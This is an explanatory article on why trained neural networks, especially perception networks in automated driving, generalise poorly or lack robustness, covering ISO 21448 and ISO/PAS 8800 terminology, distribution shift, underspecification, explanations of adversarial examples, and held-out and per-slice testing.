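# Insufficient generalisation and insufficient robustness as causes of neural network errors, and the tests for each

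## What do insufficient generalisation and insufficient robustness mean?

Safety engineers trace many errors of trained neural networks to two weaknesses, insufficient generalisation and insufficient robustness. A network generalises insufficiently if it performs worse than its task requires on inputs that differ from its training data. It is insufficiently robust if a slight disturbance to an input it otherwise handles correctly makes its output wrong. The present use of both terms comes mainly from automated driving, where networks detect pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images and manufacturers have to argue that a car is safe before they sell it. Makers of driverless trains, aircraft systems and medical imaging software face much the same problem.

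### Learning from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A network for road scenes might take in the pixel values of an image and output a list of objects with their classes and positions. Developers collect example images rather than write rules for what a stop sign looks like. Annotators label what is in each image, and a training program compares the network's output with those labels. A formula called the loss function expresses the discrepancy as a number, and the program adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the network processes images that were not in the collection.

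The loss on those later images is what matters for safety. The definition in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) is the standard one. The generalisation error of a model $f$ is the expected loss over everything it may meet:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f(x), y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer, $\ell$ is the loss, and $P$ is the probability distribution of inputs and answers in actual use. For a yes-or-no task with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R(f)$ is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer.

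Nobody knows $P$, so training minimises a substitute, the average loss over the $n$ examples in the collection:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

How good the substitute is depends on the collection, which should consist of independent draws from $P$. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that this is hard to achieve for road scenes, where rare events are numerous and together too likely to ignore. They add that the usual loss functions weight every example equally, although confusing a person with the road is far worse than confusing a bus with a truck.

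Conventional software starts from a written specification, and testers check the program against it. Burton (2022) observes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a network's training data stand in for most of that specification. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", for example, leaves open which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the network must find one, how much of the body a parked car may hide, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Engineers can settle these points, but they cannot write down the right output for every possible image, because the combinations of pixels are practically endless. Abrecht and colleagues also see an advantage in not needing a full specification, because people use networks precisely for problems they cannot specify. But without one, two networks can reach the same score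 on their loss functions and still have quite different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

What engineers can write is a kind of contract, which Burton states as

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$, the output of the machine-learning system $M$ must satisfy the guarantees $G$. For example, an assumption might be that a sign is within fifty metres in daylight, and the matching guarantee might be that the system reports it in nine frames out of ten. Engineers cannot check this for all inputs, so they infer it from samples and use an acceptance criterion, which limits how often the guarantee may fail.

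The assumptions depend heavily on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system's makers intend it to work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the term in ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. An ODD is a description in words ("motorway, dry, up to 130 km/h"), and no such description can determine which pixels the network will receive.

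### From a gap in the data to a missed stop sign

Abrecht and colleagues use traffic signs to show how a weakness becomes an accident. Suppose a car uses a network to detect signs, and the network's training images include no example of one sign that orders drivers to stop. Training on these images leaves the network with an insufficiency, a latent weakness that may go unnoticed for months while the car encounters only familiar signs. The appearance of the unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition, a circumstance in the input that exposes the insufficiency. The network does not recognise the sign, which is an error, and the car drives on into the junction, which is a failure of the whole system.

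The chain from an unfamiliar sign to a failure can break at several points. The network may classify the sign correctly even though it was not trained on any like it. Or it may misclassify the sign as a different one that also requires drivers to stop, in which case the output is wrong but the car still stops. Burton emphasises the processing after the network, such as plausibility checks or a comparison with radar, and uses the term "failure" only when this processing does not sufficiently compensate for the wrong output.

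The car could also fail to stop at an ordinary sign, one well represented in the training images, because somebody has put an adversarial patch in the scene. The patch is a pattern computed to mislead the network, and it makes the network miss the sign. This error comes from brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change sharply when the input changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. The output is the same in both cases, but a few thousand photographs of the rare sign would fix the first and might do nothing for the second. This is the practical reason for separating the two causes. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that engineers have to work on the sources of errors, because very different triggers can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies.

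The literature has several names for each step. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) use "error" and "failure" in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, a paper on highly automated driving (HAD) with deep neural networks (DNNs). ISO and Abrecht and colleagues use longer terms.

| Step in the stop-sign case | ISO; Abrecht and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Burton |
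|---|---|---|---|
| The training images lack this kind of sign | safety concern (Abrecht and colleagues only) | acquired reason | cause |
| The network has a latent weakness | functional insufficiency | DNN insufficiency | insufficiency |
| The unfamiliar sign comes into view | triggering condition | triggering event | triggering condition |
| The network does not report it | output insufficiency | error | error |
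| The car does not stop | hazardous behaviour | failure | failure |

The pattern predates these papers. Burton takes it from the dependability model of Avizienis and colleagues (2004), in which a fault leads to an erroneous state in a computer system, which in turn leads to a failure.

A car may also miss a stop sign because a memory cell flips, or because a programmer overlooked a division by zero and the software halts. Such faults belong to functional safety, which is covered by an older series of standards, ISO 26262. That series deals with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers cases where these faults are absent and every part works as built, but the car is still dangerous. ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be regarded as another systematic fault. It keeps the two separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function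 is safe and addresses deviations from it, whereas ISO 21448 addresses hazards caused by the intended function itself or by the way engineers have implemented it. The network that misses the unfamiliar sign, for example, performs every multiplication and addition correctly.

The distinction between software faults and insufficiencies is less clear at the network's input. Sämann and colleagues count image data lost to a buffer overflow among the disturbances that a network should withstand. The overflow is a conventional software fault, but the network's misreading of the slightly damaged image is an insufficiency, and a thorough investigation would record both.

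### The two definitions

According to Sämann and colleagues, insufficient generalisation shows when the distribution of the input data differs from that of the training data, and the larger the difference, the more accuracy drops. For example, a street-scene network trained on European-looking cities will be less accurate in Asian ones. Mounting the camera at a new angle or fitting a different lens also changes the input data. Such differences can arise within the ODD too, through new car models, painted walls or a change in how pedestrians dress. Abrecht and colleagues add the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when putting together many of the existing datasets. A detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

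Practically every network does somewhat worse on new data than on its training data, so the definition needs a threshold. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* calls generalisation insufficient when the probability of failure exceeds the requirement that engineers have derived from the safety objectives. Whether a network generalises well enough therefore depends on what it is used for. The same detector could be good enough for a parking aid that beeps but not nearly good enough for a driverless taxi. ISO similarly counts a limitation as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that, it is a "potential" functional insufficiency.

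A lack of robustness, again for Sämann and colleagues, is a loss of performance due to perturbations in the input. Dust, raindrops or dead insects on the camera are the everyday case. The other case is deliberate: an attacker puts stickers or foil on an object, or on the lens, in a pattern that looks harmless to people and completely changes the network's output. Burton likewise includes natural and intentional disturbances and defines robustness as resilience to slight changes in the inputs. Engineers usually measure it around one input at a time. A network $f$ is robust at an input $x$, up to a distance $\varepsilon$, if

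$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

This formula concerns the neighbourhood of a single image, whereas the generalisation error is an average over all the images that the network may receive. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A network that output "no sign" for every image would be perfectly robust by this formula and would miss every sign. A very accurate network may still have no robustness to a patch that hardly ever occurs on a real road.

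Under the looser notion of brittleness, the disturbance can also change many pixels. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a photograph of a monkey and the network then detected a person. They also count flicker in video as brittleness. A detector finds an object in one frame and loses it in the next, though the two frames hardly differ, so the tracking software gets an interrupted signal.

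In Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, the definitions lead to different remedies and measurements. When the detector misclassifies people because it generalises insufficiently, he names underspecification as a cause and proposes balancing the training set and measuring coverage of the ODD. When it overlooks people because it is insufficiently robust, he proposes adversarial training, which adds deliberately manipulated images to the training set, and measuring how much perturbation the detector withstands.

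Researchers disagree on how to classify some cases. Sämann and colleagues put differences in weather, which would include fog, under generalisation, while Burton puts poor weather under robustness.

### Where the names come from

The vocabulary arose because carmakers needed a standard for cars in which nothing has broken. In January 2019, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the forerunner of ISO 21448. It was a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its scope already included hazards from "functional insufficiencies", but ISO (2019) still used the term "triggering events", which Sämann and colleagues adopted.

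Sämann, at the supplier Valeo, and Schlicht and Hüger, at Volkswagen, were not satisfied with it. The document considered machine learning only for cars in which a human driver monitors the system and steps in, and they found it too general to be of much practical use. They proposed five insufficiencies of their own and claimed that these cover the field. Lack of generalisation and lack of robustness concern the network's input. The remaining three concern other parts:

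- Lack of explainability: nobody can say rigorously which features of an image led to the output, or by what rule.
- Lack of plausibility: the network reports a pedestrian of impossible size or in a place that physics excludes, or attaches high confidence to a wrong answer.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs more time, memory or computation than the car's hardware can spare.

These are not all causes in the same sense. A network that nobody can explain may still be right every time, but without an explanation engineers cannot find or rule out the weaknesses that do produce errors. An implausible output is itself already an error. Inefficiency is closer to a cause, since an answer that arrives too late can do the same damage as a wrong one. Sämann and colleagues also divide the reasons for the insufficiencies into nature and nurture. The "inherited" reasons lie in the principles of present-day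 AI, and they accept these as given. Developers introduce the "acquired" ones through the specification, the data, the network's design and the training.

Willers, Sudholt, Raafatnia and Abrecht (2020) published a second list in the same year. It named nine "safety concerns", including brittleness, unreliable confidence values, dependence on label quality, and a training set that approximates the real world poorly. Abrecht and colleagues later revised the list to fourteen concerns and sorted them by origin.

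| Origin | Safety concerns in the revised list of Abrecht and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The open world | No one can specify the ODD in full detail; the data cover it incompletely; the world changes over time |
| Data | Test data leak into development; labels are poor; the data carry biases; development data and actual use do not match |
| The network | Design and training choices have side effects; uncertainty is hard to quantify; the network is brittle; people cannot understand how it reaches its output |
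| Analysis and evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation diverge; metrics ignore safety; the outputs for rare cases are unknown |

None of the fourteen entries has "generalisation" as its heading, but those on incomplete coverage, change over time, biases, and the mismatch between development and use are mostly about it. One entry, brittleness, is almost entirely about robustness. The lists differ because Sämann and colleagues name properties that a network lacks, while Abrecht and colleagues name the sources of the lack, and many separate sources contribute to poor generalisation. Abrecht and colleagues say openly that their concerns overlap, which they accept because the list is meant to ensure that engineers overlook nothing. They also mention a rival scheme by Schwalbe and colleagues with four insufficiencies (black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal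 logic and instability), so the division into five is not definitive.

Some of the other entries also matter when investigating an error. If annotators have labelled stop signs wrongly, the network may reproduce their mistake on familiar images, and neither of the two main causes describes that well. If nearly identical frames of one video are in both the training set and the test set, the network's test score will be too high and will hide weak generalisation until the car is on the road.

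The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced the provisional document in June 2022. ISO extended it to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added a clause on what manufacturers must do once the cars are in use. A functional insufficiency now takes one of two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the written specification, and one of ISO's examples is the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range. This division is awkward to apply to machine learning. An error on the unfamiliar stop sign comes from an insufficiency of specification if nobody listed the sign, but from a performance insufficiency if somebody listed it and nobody collected pictures of it. Where data take the place of a specification, those two omissions can be hard to tell apart. The introduction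 to the standard lists "lack of robustness", but not generalisation separately, among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour, and notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

In December 2024, ISO published guidance specific to AI as ISO/PAS 8800, also a provisional document. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It has its own causal model, with a cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes. UL Solutions, a safety testing and certification company, illustrates the model with an incomplete data specification that leaves a whole class of animals out of the training set. The car may then meet such an animal on the road. Abrecht and colleagues say that the earlier list of safety concerns helped to inspire the document. A draft from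 August 2024 has separate headings for out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike anything in the training set), distributional shift and "robust learning", which roughly preserves the split between the two causes.

The document focuses on machine learning in general, and ISO states that it does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Engineers have to supply those details themselves, with some help from worked examples such as *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), in which BSI, the British standards body, applies the framework to object detection. The wording may well change again, because ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

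## Why do trained networks have these weaknesses?

A training program can work exactly as its developers intended and still produce a network with both weaknesses, because it only lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, $\hat{R}(f)$, and the expected loss in actual use the true risk, $R(f)$. The two can differ greatly. For example, a program could store every training image with its label, return that label whenever it received the same image, and answer "no pedestrian" to all others. Its empirical risk would be zero if every label were right, but it would miss every pedestrian on the road, where no image recurs pixel for pixel.

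Real networks fail less drastically and for several reasons. To separate these, let $R_{\text{train}}(f)$ be the expected loss on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Then

$$R(f) = \hat{R}(f) + \left[R_{\text{train}}(f) - \hat{R}(f)\right] + \left[R(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f)\right]$$

An underfitted network has a high empirical risk because it does badly even on its training examples. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but worse on new ones from the same source, so the first bracket is large. The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the source of the training data and the conditions of use.

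The first bracket is usually positive because training picks parameters that do well on the particular examples used, and part of that success is luck. If someone fixed the network before drawing the examples, its average loss on them would be a fair estimate of $R_{\text{train}}(f)$. Developers therefore test the network on examples held back from training. But if the test images come from the same source as the training images, the test score only estimates $R_{\text{train}}(f)$, and the second bracket remains unknown.

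### Complexity, coverage and labels

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue that a model can perform at its best only if the complexity of the task, the expressiveness of the model and the complexity it actually reaches in training match. A shallow network underfits when it has to detect objects in street scenes, because it ignores relations that matter. A deep network that only has to fit a simple curve may overfit by also fitting the noise in the measurements. They add that too much data for a simple task can also cause overfitting. This is doubtful, because extra independent examples normally make noise harder to fit. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, attribute overfitting to a lack of data.

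The number of parameters doesn't determine how well a network generalises either. Networks with more parameters than training examples often generalise well, as Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) note in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. According to Burton, a single network can also overfit in some parts of the operational design domain and underfit in others. For example, it might memorise its few night scenes and miss distinctions among thousands of daytime ones. Learning theory provides formal bounds on the gap between empirical and expected risk, but they generally assume that the samples are independent and sufficiently numerous, and that the distribution is the same in training and use. Burton and Herd point out that these conditions often don't hold in practice.

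Gaps in coverage are unavoidable for a task like driving. If engineers describe a scene by ten attributes, such as weather, time of day and road type, and each has five possible values, there are almost ten million combinations. A million images could cover at most about a tenth of them. A network can often fill such gaps by combining what it has learned about rain with what it has learned about night, but the empirical risk doesn't measure whether it does so correctly.

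Label errors distort both training and testing. If annotators mislabel 3% of the test images at random, a flawless network will appear to make errors on 3% of them. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the network may learn them, and its errors will then count as correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators. Burton and Herd warn that unconscious bias can concentrate labelling errors in particular classes, and that automatically scaling and converting data from several sources can introduce further errors.

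### Three kinds of distribution shift

Houben and colleagues list eight common names for distribution shift, including "covariate shift", "concept drift" and "dataset bias", and researchers often use them loosely. The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and right answers $y$ factorises in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the kinds of shift can be distinguished more precisely by which factor changes.

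| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, how often each input occurs | $p(y \mid x)$ | A carmaker fits a new camera, and images become darker |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, how often each answer is right | $p(x \mid y)$ | A screening clinic adopts a network from a specialist hospital, where far more patients had the disease |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given input | possibly $p(x)$ | A road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning |

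Covariate shift causes errors because the network has learned an approximation that is good where the training data were dense but may be wrong elsewhere. Houben and colleagues mention that different imaging protocols can cause the same problem in medicine.

Label shift can make even a well-calibrated network wrong. Suppose a shadow on a scan is three times as likely in patients with a disease as in patients without it. If half of the training patients had the disease, the right probability for a scan with this shadow is 75%. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the right probability for the same scan is 25%.

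Under concept shift, the old training labels become wrong, so collecting more of the old images makes the problem worse. Real changes tend to mix the three kinds of shift. For example, a move to another country brings different streets, a different share of cyclists and some signs with different meanings.

### Spurious cues and underspecification

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. Ink predicted the label well in the training data, so a network would have to use it to reach the lowest possible $R_{\text{train}}(f)$. In a clinic, however, the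 network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before any doctor has marked the lesion. More images from the same source would not have helped, because ink would have predicted cancer in those too.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and we would expect every network trained on such data to share it. They study a different problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many networks with nearly the same risk on the training distribution. Some of these networks may work well under new conditions and others badly, but the procedure cannot distinguish them, so the network the developers get depends partly on chance.

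In one experiment, researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test set, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images.

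In a similar experiment, researchers trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in how the last stage of training began. The researchers compared two of them closely and found that their predicted probabilities were about equally reliable for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly differed in reliability for a fifth, new type. Performance also varied more on images from the new camera. There were only 287 of these, against 3,712 images in the standard test set, but a statistical test indicated that sample size did not explain the greater variation.

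The random seed used in training can change a patient's diagnosis even when the camera stays the same. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on five kinds of medical images, fifty for each combination of dataset and network design. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of them from the best network in their group. Yet networks in the same group disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of images, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. Part of the apparent equality comes from small test sets, since accuracy within one ultrasound group varied by up to 16%. Even so, a hospital with the same test data would have had no sound basis for choosing one network over another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that it takes stronger evidence to show that one medical imaging model outperforms another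 once variation between seeds is taken into account.

### Why small perturbations can change the output

In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image classifiers could fail on images altered too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and still disagree about why they exist.

An early explanation, by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose that a network computes a score for "stop sign" as a weighted sum of its $n$ input values, $w \cdot x$. An attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, the score changes by

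$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

which grows in proportion to $n$ if the weights keep their typical size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072, so with weights of equal size the attack moves the score about 55 times as far as typical random noise. This is why a network can tolerate a noisy sensor and still be helpless against an attacker.

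Real networks are not linear, though. If a network were nearly linear around an image, attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the best direction each time, would work no better than single-step attacks, but they do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and propose a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all possible images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network reached that confidence. For an ordinary classifier of 32-by-32-pixel images, the samples for a class varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class vary along only 10 to 20. Most of the samples looked like noise to people.

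If the "cat" set fills nearly all the dimensions of image space, then any photograph of a dog lies close to it. The researchers calculated this for a simplified set, an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the ellipsoid's average radius. With $D = 3{,}072$ and the radii they chose, it falls from about 500 for a set of few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all. In 18 real networks, lower dimensionality went with greater robustness and with a greater distance from random images. The last two measurements are not independent, however. Where the search reaches the set after a short distance, the samples retain most of the noise from which they started, and noise has nearly the full number of dimensions.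 The correlation with robustness is better evidence, but it doesn't show which causes which.

A third explanation looks to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

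$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims that ordinary images contain many predictive features that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes to the image. People can't see these features, but training makes use of them because they help predict the label.

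In their main experiment, they altered ordinary photographs imperceptibly until a standard network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose the new class at random. In another they always moved each class to the same other class, so that what a person could see in the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong label.

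| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks can hardly have reached their accuracy by learning from the visible content, so the tiny alterations must have carried information that also holds for real cats and dogs. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images then produced a fairly robust network.

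Several research groups published critical comments on this result, but according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. Fragile features are not the only cause, however. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no such useful information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that usefulness for one kind of training is too low a standard, because a truly useful feature should remain useful under other learning methods.

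More recent work asks how networks represent features internally. A layer with 20 values can represent 100 features if it assigns each one a direction in 20-dimensional space, but these directions cannot all be perpendicular. This arrangement is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length one, then reading off feature $j$ from the layer's values $h$ gives

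$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Interference from other features stays small for natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many irrelevant features so that their interference adds up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and that changing robustness changes the amount of superposition.

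In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the directions of the features in small artificial networks to predict the best perturbation for an attack. The perturbations that a standard attack program found were nearly parallel to the predicted one (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The results for image classifiers were less clear. With ten classes represented in two dimensions, interference predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

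The fragile-feature and superposition explanations are compatible, since the first concerns what the data contain and the second concerns how the network stores it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect them with a toy model that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, 70 of them made fragile by a small amplitude. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to store in the same space. The design made this outcome likely, because the fragile features were thirty times weaker than the others and the size of the attack depended on the average size of the whole input, so the attack could easily swamp them.

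### Do more data and larger models remove the weaknesses?

More data helps with generalisation when it fills a gap in coverage, and a larger model helps when a smaller one underfits. Neither removes the ambiguity between equally good networks. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. Its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, was 52.0%, twice that of ResNet-50. But two copies of the larger model disagreed on a quarter of these photographs, compared with 6% of the ordinary test images.

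Lockfisch and colleagues found in 2025 that a network's size affects agreement between its copies mainly through accuracy. They compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million. On breast ultrasound, the larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all fifty copies agreed grew by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy stayed at about 83% and the overall level of agreement also stayed about the same, but about 5% of the images switched between agreement and disagreement. A larger network can therefore make the diagnosis less dependable for some patients even when the averages don't change.

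Scale alone has done less for robustness. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from a massive collection. The set of images that it matches closely with "a photo of a bedroom" extends along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, about as many as the set for a string of random letters. Wider layers should in theory reduce interference, but only if training uses the extra dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers with 384 dimensions, but the data effectively occupied only 29. When they increased weight decay, which is commonly used to limit overfitting by keeping the parameters small, the number fell to 6 and the attacks followed the interference pattern much more closely.

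Adversarial training has a much larger effect, and extra data do help there. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018, for a simple statistical model, that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Developers of the most robust networks now add synthetic images to supply these extra examples. In the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues, an ordinary classifier of 32-by-32-pixel images classified 0% correctly when attackers could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, while one of the most robust networks classified 71% correctly. The 71% is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

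## How is generalisation tested before deployment?

The simplest test uses examples that developers set aside from their own collection. They compare designs and settings on one part of these, the validation set, and leave the rest, the test set, untouched until the final measurement. If the test images are independent draws from the training source, the error rate on them is a fair estimate of $R_{\text{train}}(f)$, the expected loss on that source. For a true error rate $p$ and $n$ test images, the standard error of the estimate is

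$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 0.2 percentage points for a network that gets 5% of 10,000 images wrong. In its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* asks developers to show that performance on test data is not significantly worse than on training data. It calls an algorithm that passes "robust", although in the terms used here the property is generalisation.

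### How leakage spoils a held-out test

The estimate is fair only if nothing about the test images has influenced development. Developers can assign all the video frames from a drive to either the training set or the test set, so that nearly identical frames don't end up in both. With medical scans, they can keep each patient's images in one set.

Reusing the test set also makes its results less reliable, though more slowly. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, allows developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but warns that without careful control this can invalidate any guarantee about generalisation. Suppose a team tests twenty networks on the same 1,000 images, and each has a true error rate of 5%. The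 standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the scores will differ by chance alone. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will appear to have an error rate of about 3.7%. In practice, networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller, but only a fresh test set removes it.

The network tested should also be the version that will run on the aircraft or vehicle. Engineers often compress or convert a trained network to fit the onboard hardware, and Cima and colleagues regard it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold afterwards. A score from the developers' own computers doesn't show whether they do.

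Even a clean held-out test does not detect a network's reliance on cues that are present throughout the source. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives hair colour as an example. If everyone in the training photographs has black hair, hair colour carries no information about gender, but a network may still rely on it and become less confident on photographs where everyone has grey hair. If hair colour and gender go together in the training photographs, the network may learn the pairing and predict the wrong gender when the pairing is reversed. A held-out set from the same source has the same hair colours and pairings, so the network passes.

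### Scores for each slice

An average score can also hide errors that a network makes on the test set. Developers can find these errors by computing a separate score for each slice, a subset of the inputs that share a property. In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian detector is tested on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds.

| Slice | Test images | Recall | Share of the test set | Share in actual use |
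|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,000 | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain by day | 800 | 95% | 8% | 20% |
| Rain at night | 200 | 70% | 2% | 10% |

The detector finds 9,810 of the 10,000 pedestrians, which gives an overall recall of 98.1%. But the test set contains far more clear weather than the car will meet. The last column is the operational profile, which states how often each kind of input occurs in use. If $w_s$ is the share of slice $s$ in that profile and $r_s$ is the recall on it, the expected recall in use is

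$$\sum_s w_s r_s = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.953$$

The detector will therefore miss 4.7% of pedestrians rather than 1.9%, and almost two thirds of those misses will happen on rainy nights. It misses three in ten pedestrians on those nights, so neither average is relevant to somebody crossing the road then.

The weighted figure also has weaknesses. With only 200 images, the recall for rainy nights could plausibly be from 64% to 76%. The calculation also assumes that each slice of the test set resembles the same slice in use. If the test images show drizzle and the car drives through cloudbursts, the recall will be wrong even with the right weights. Choosing those weights also requires knowing the operational profile.

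That last requirement was hard to meet in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study that Airbus Protect and two partners carried out for the agency. One of its test cases was a network that transcribes radio traffic between pilots and air traffic controllers. Women spoke 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to their share of about 5% among pilots worldwide. But they spoke 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a reference figure of 20%, and the researchers rated this as inadequate representation. The surplus is useful for slice testing because it makes the score for women's voices more precise, and weighting can correct the average. Accents were harder to assess because the recordings had 67 of them and the researchers found no figures on how common each one is in aviation.

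The boundaries between slices also matter. For a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft, the same researchers divided the distance to the other aircraft into four risk classes. Almost 95% of the 94 million table entries fell into the class they had named "safe" (more than 2,000 feet), and none into "average risk". They concluded that they had drawn the boundaries badly but did not change them, because experts on the task should set such boundaries and not adjust them afterwards to suit the data.

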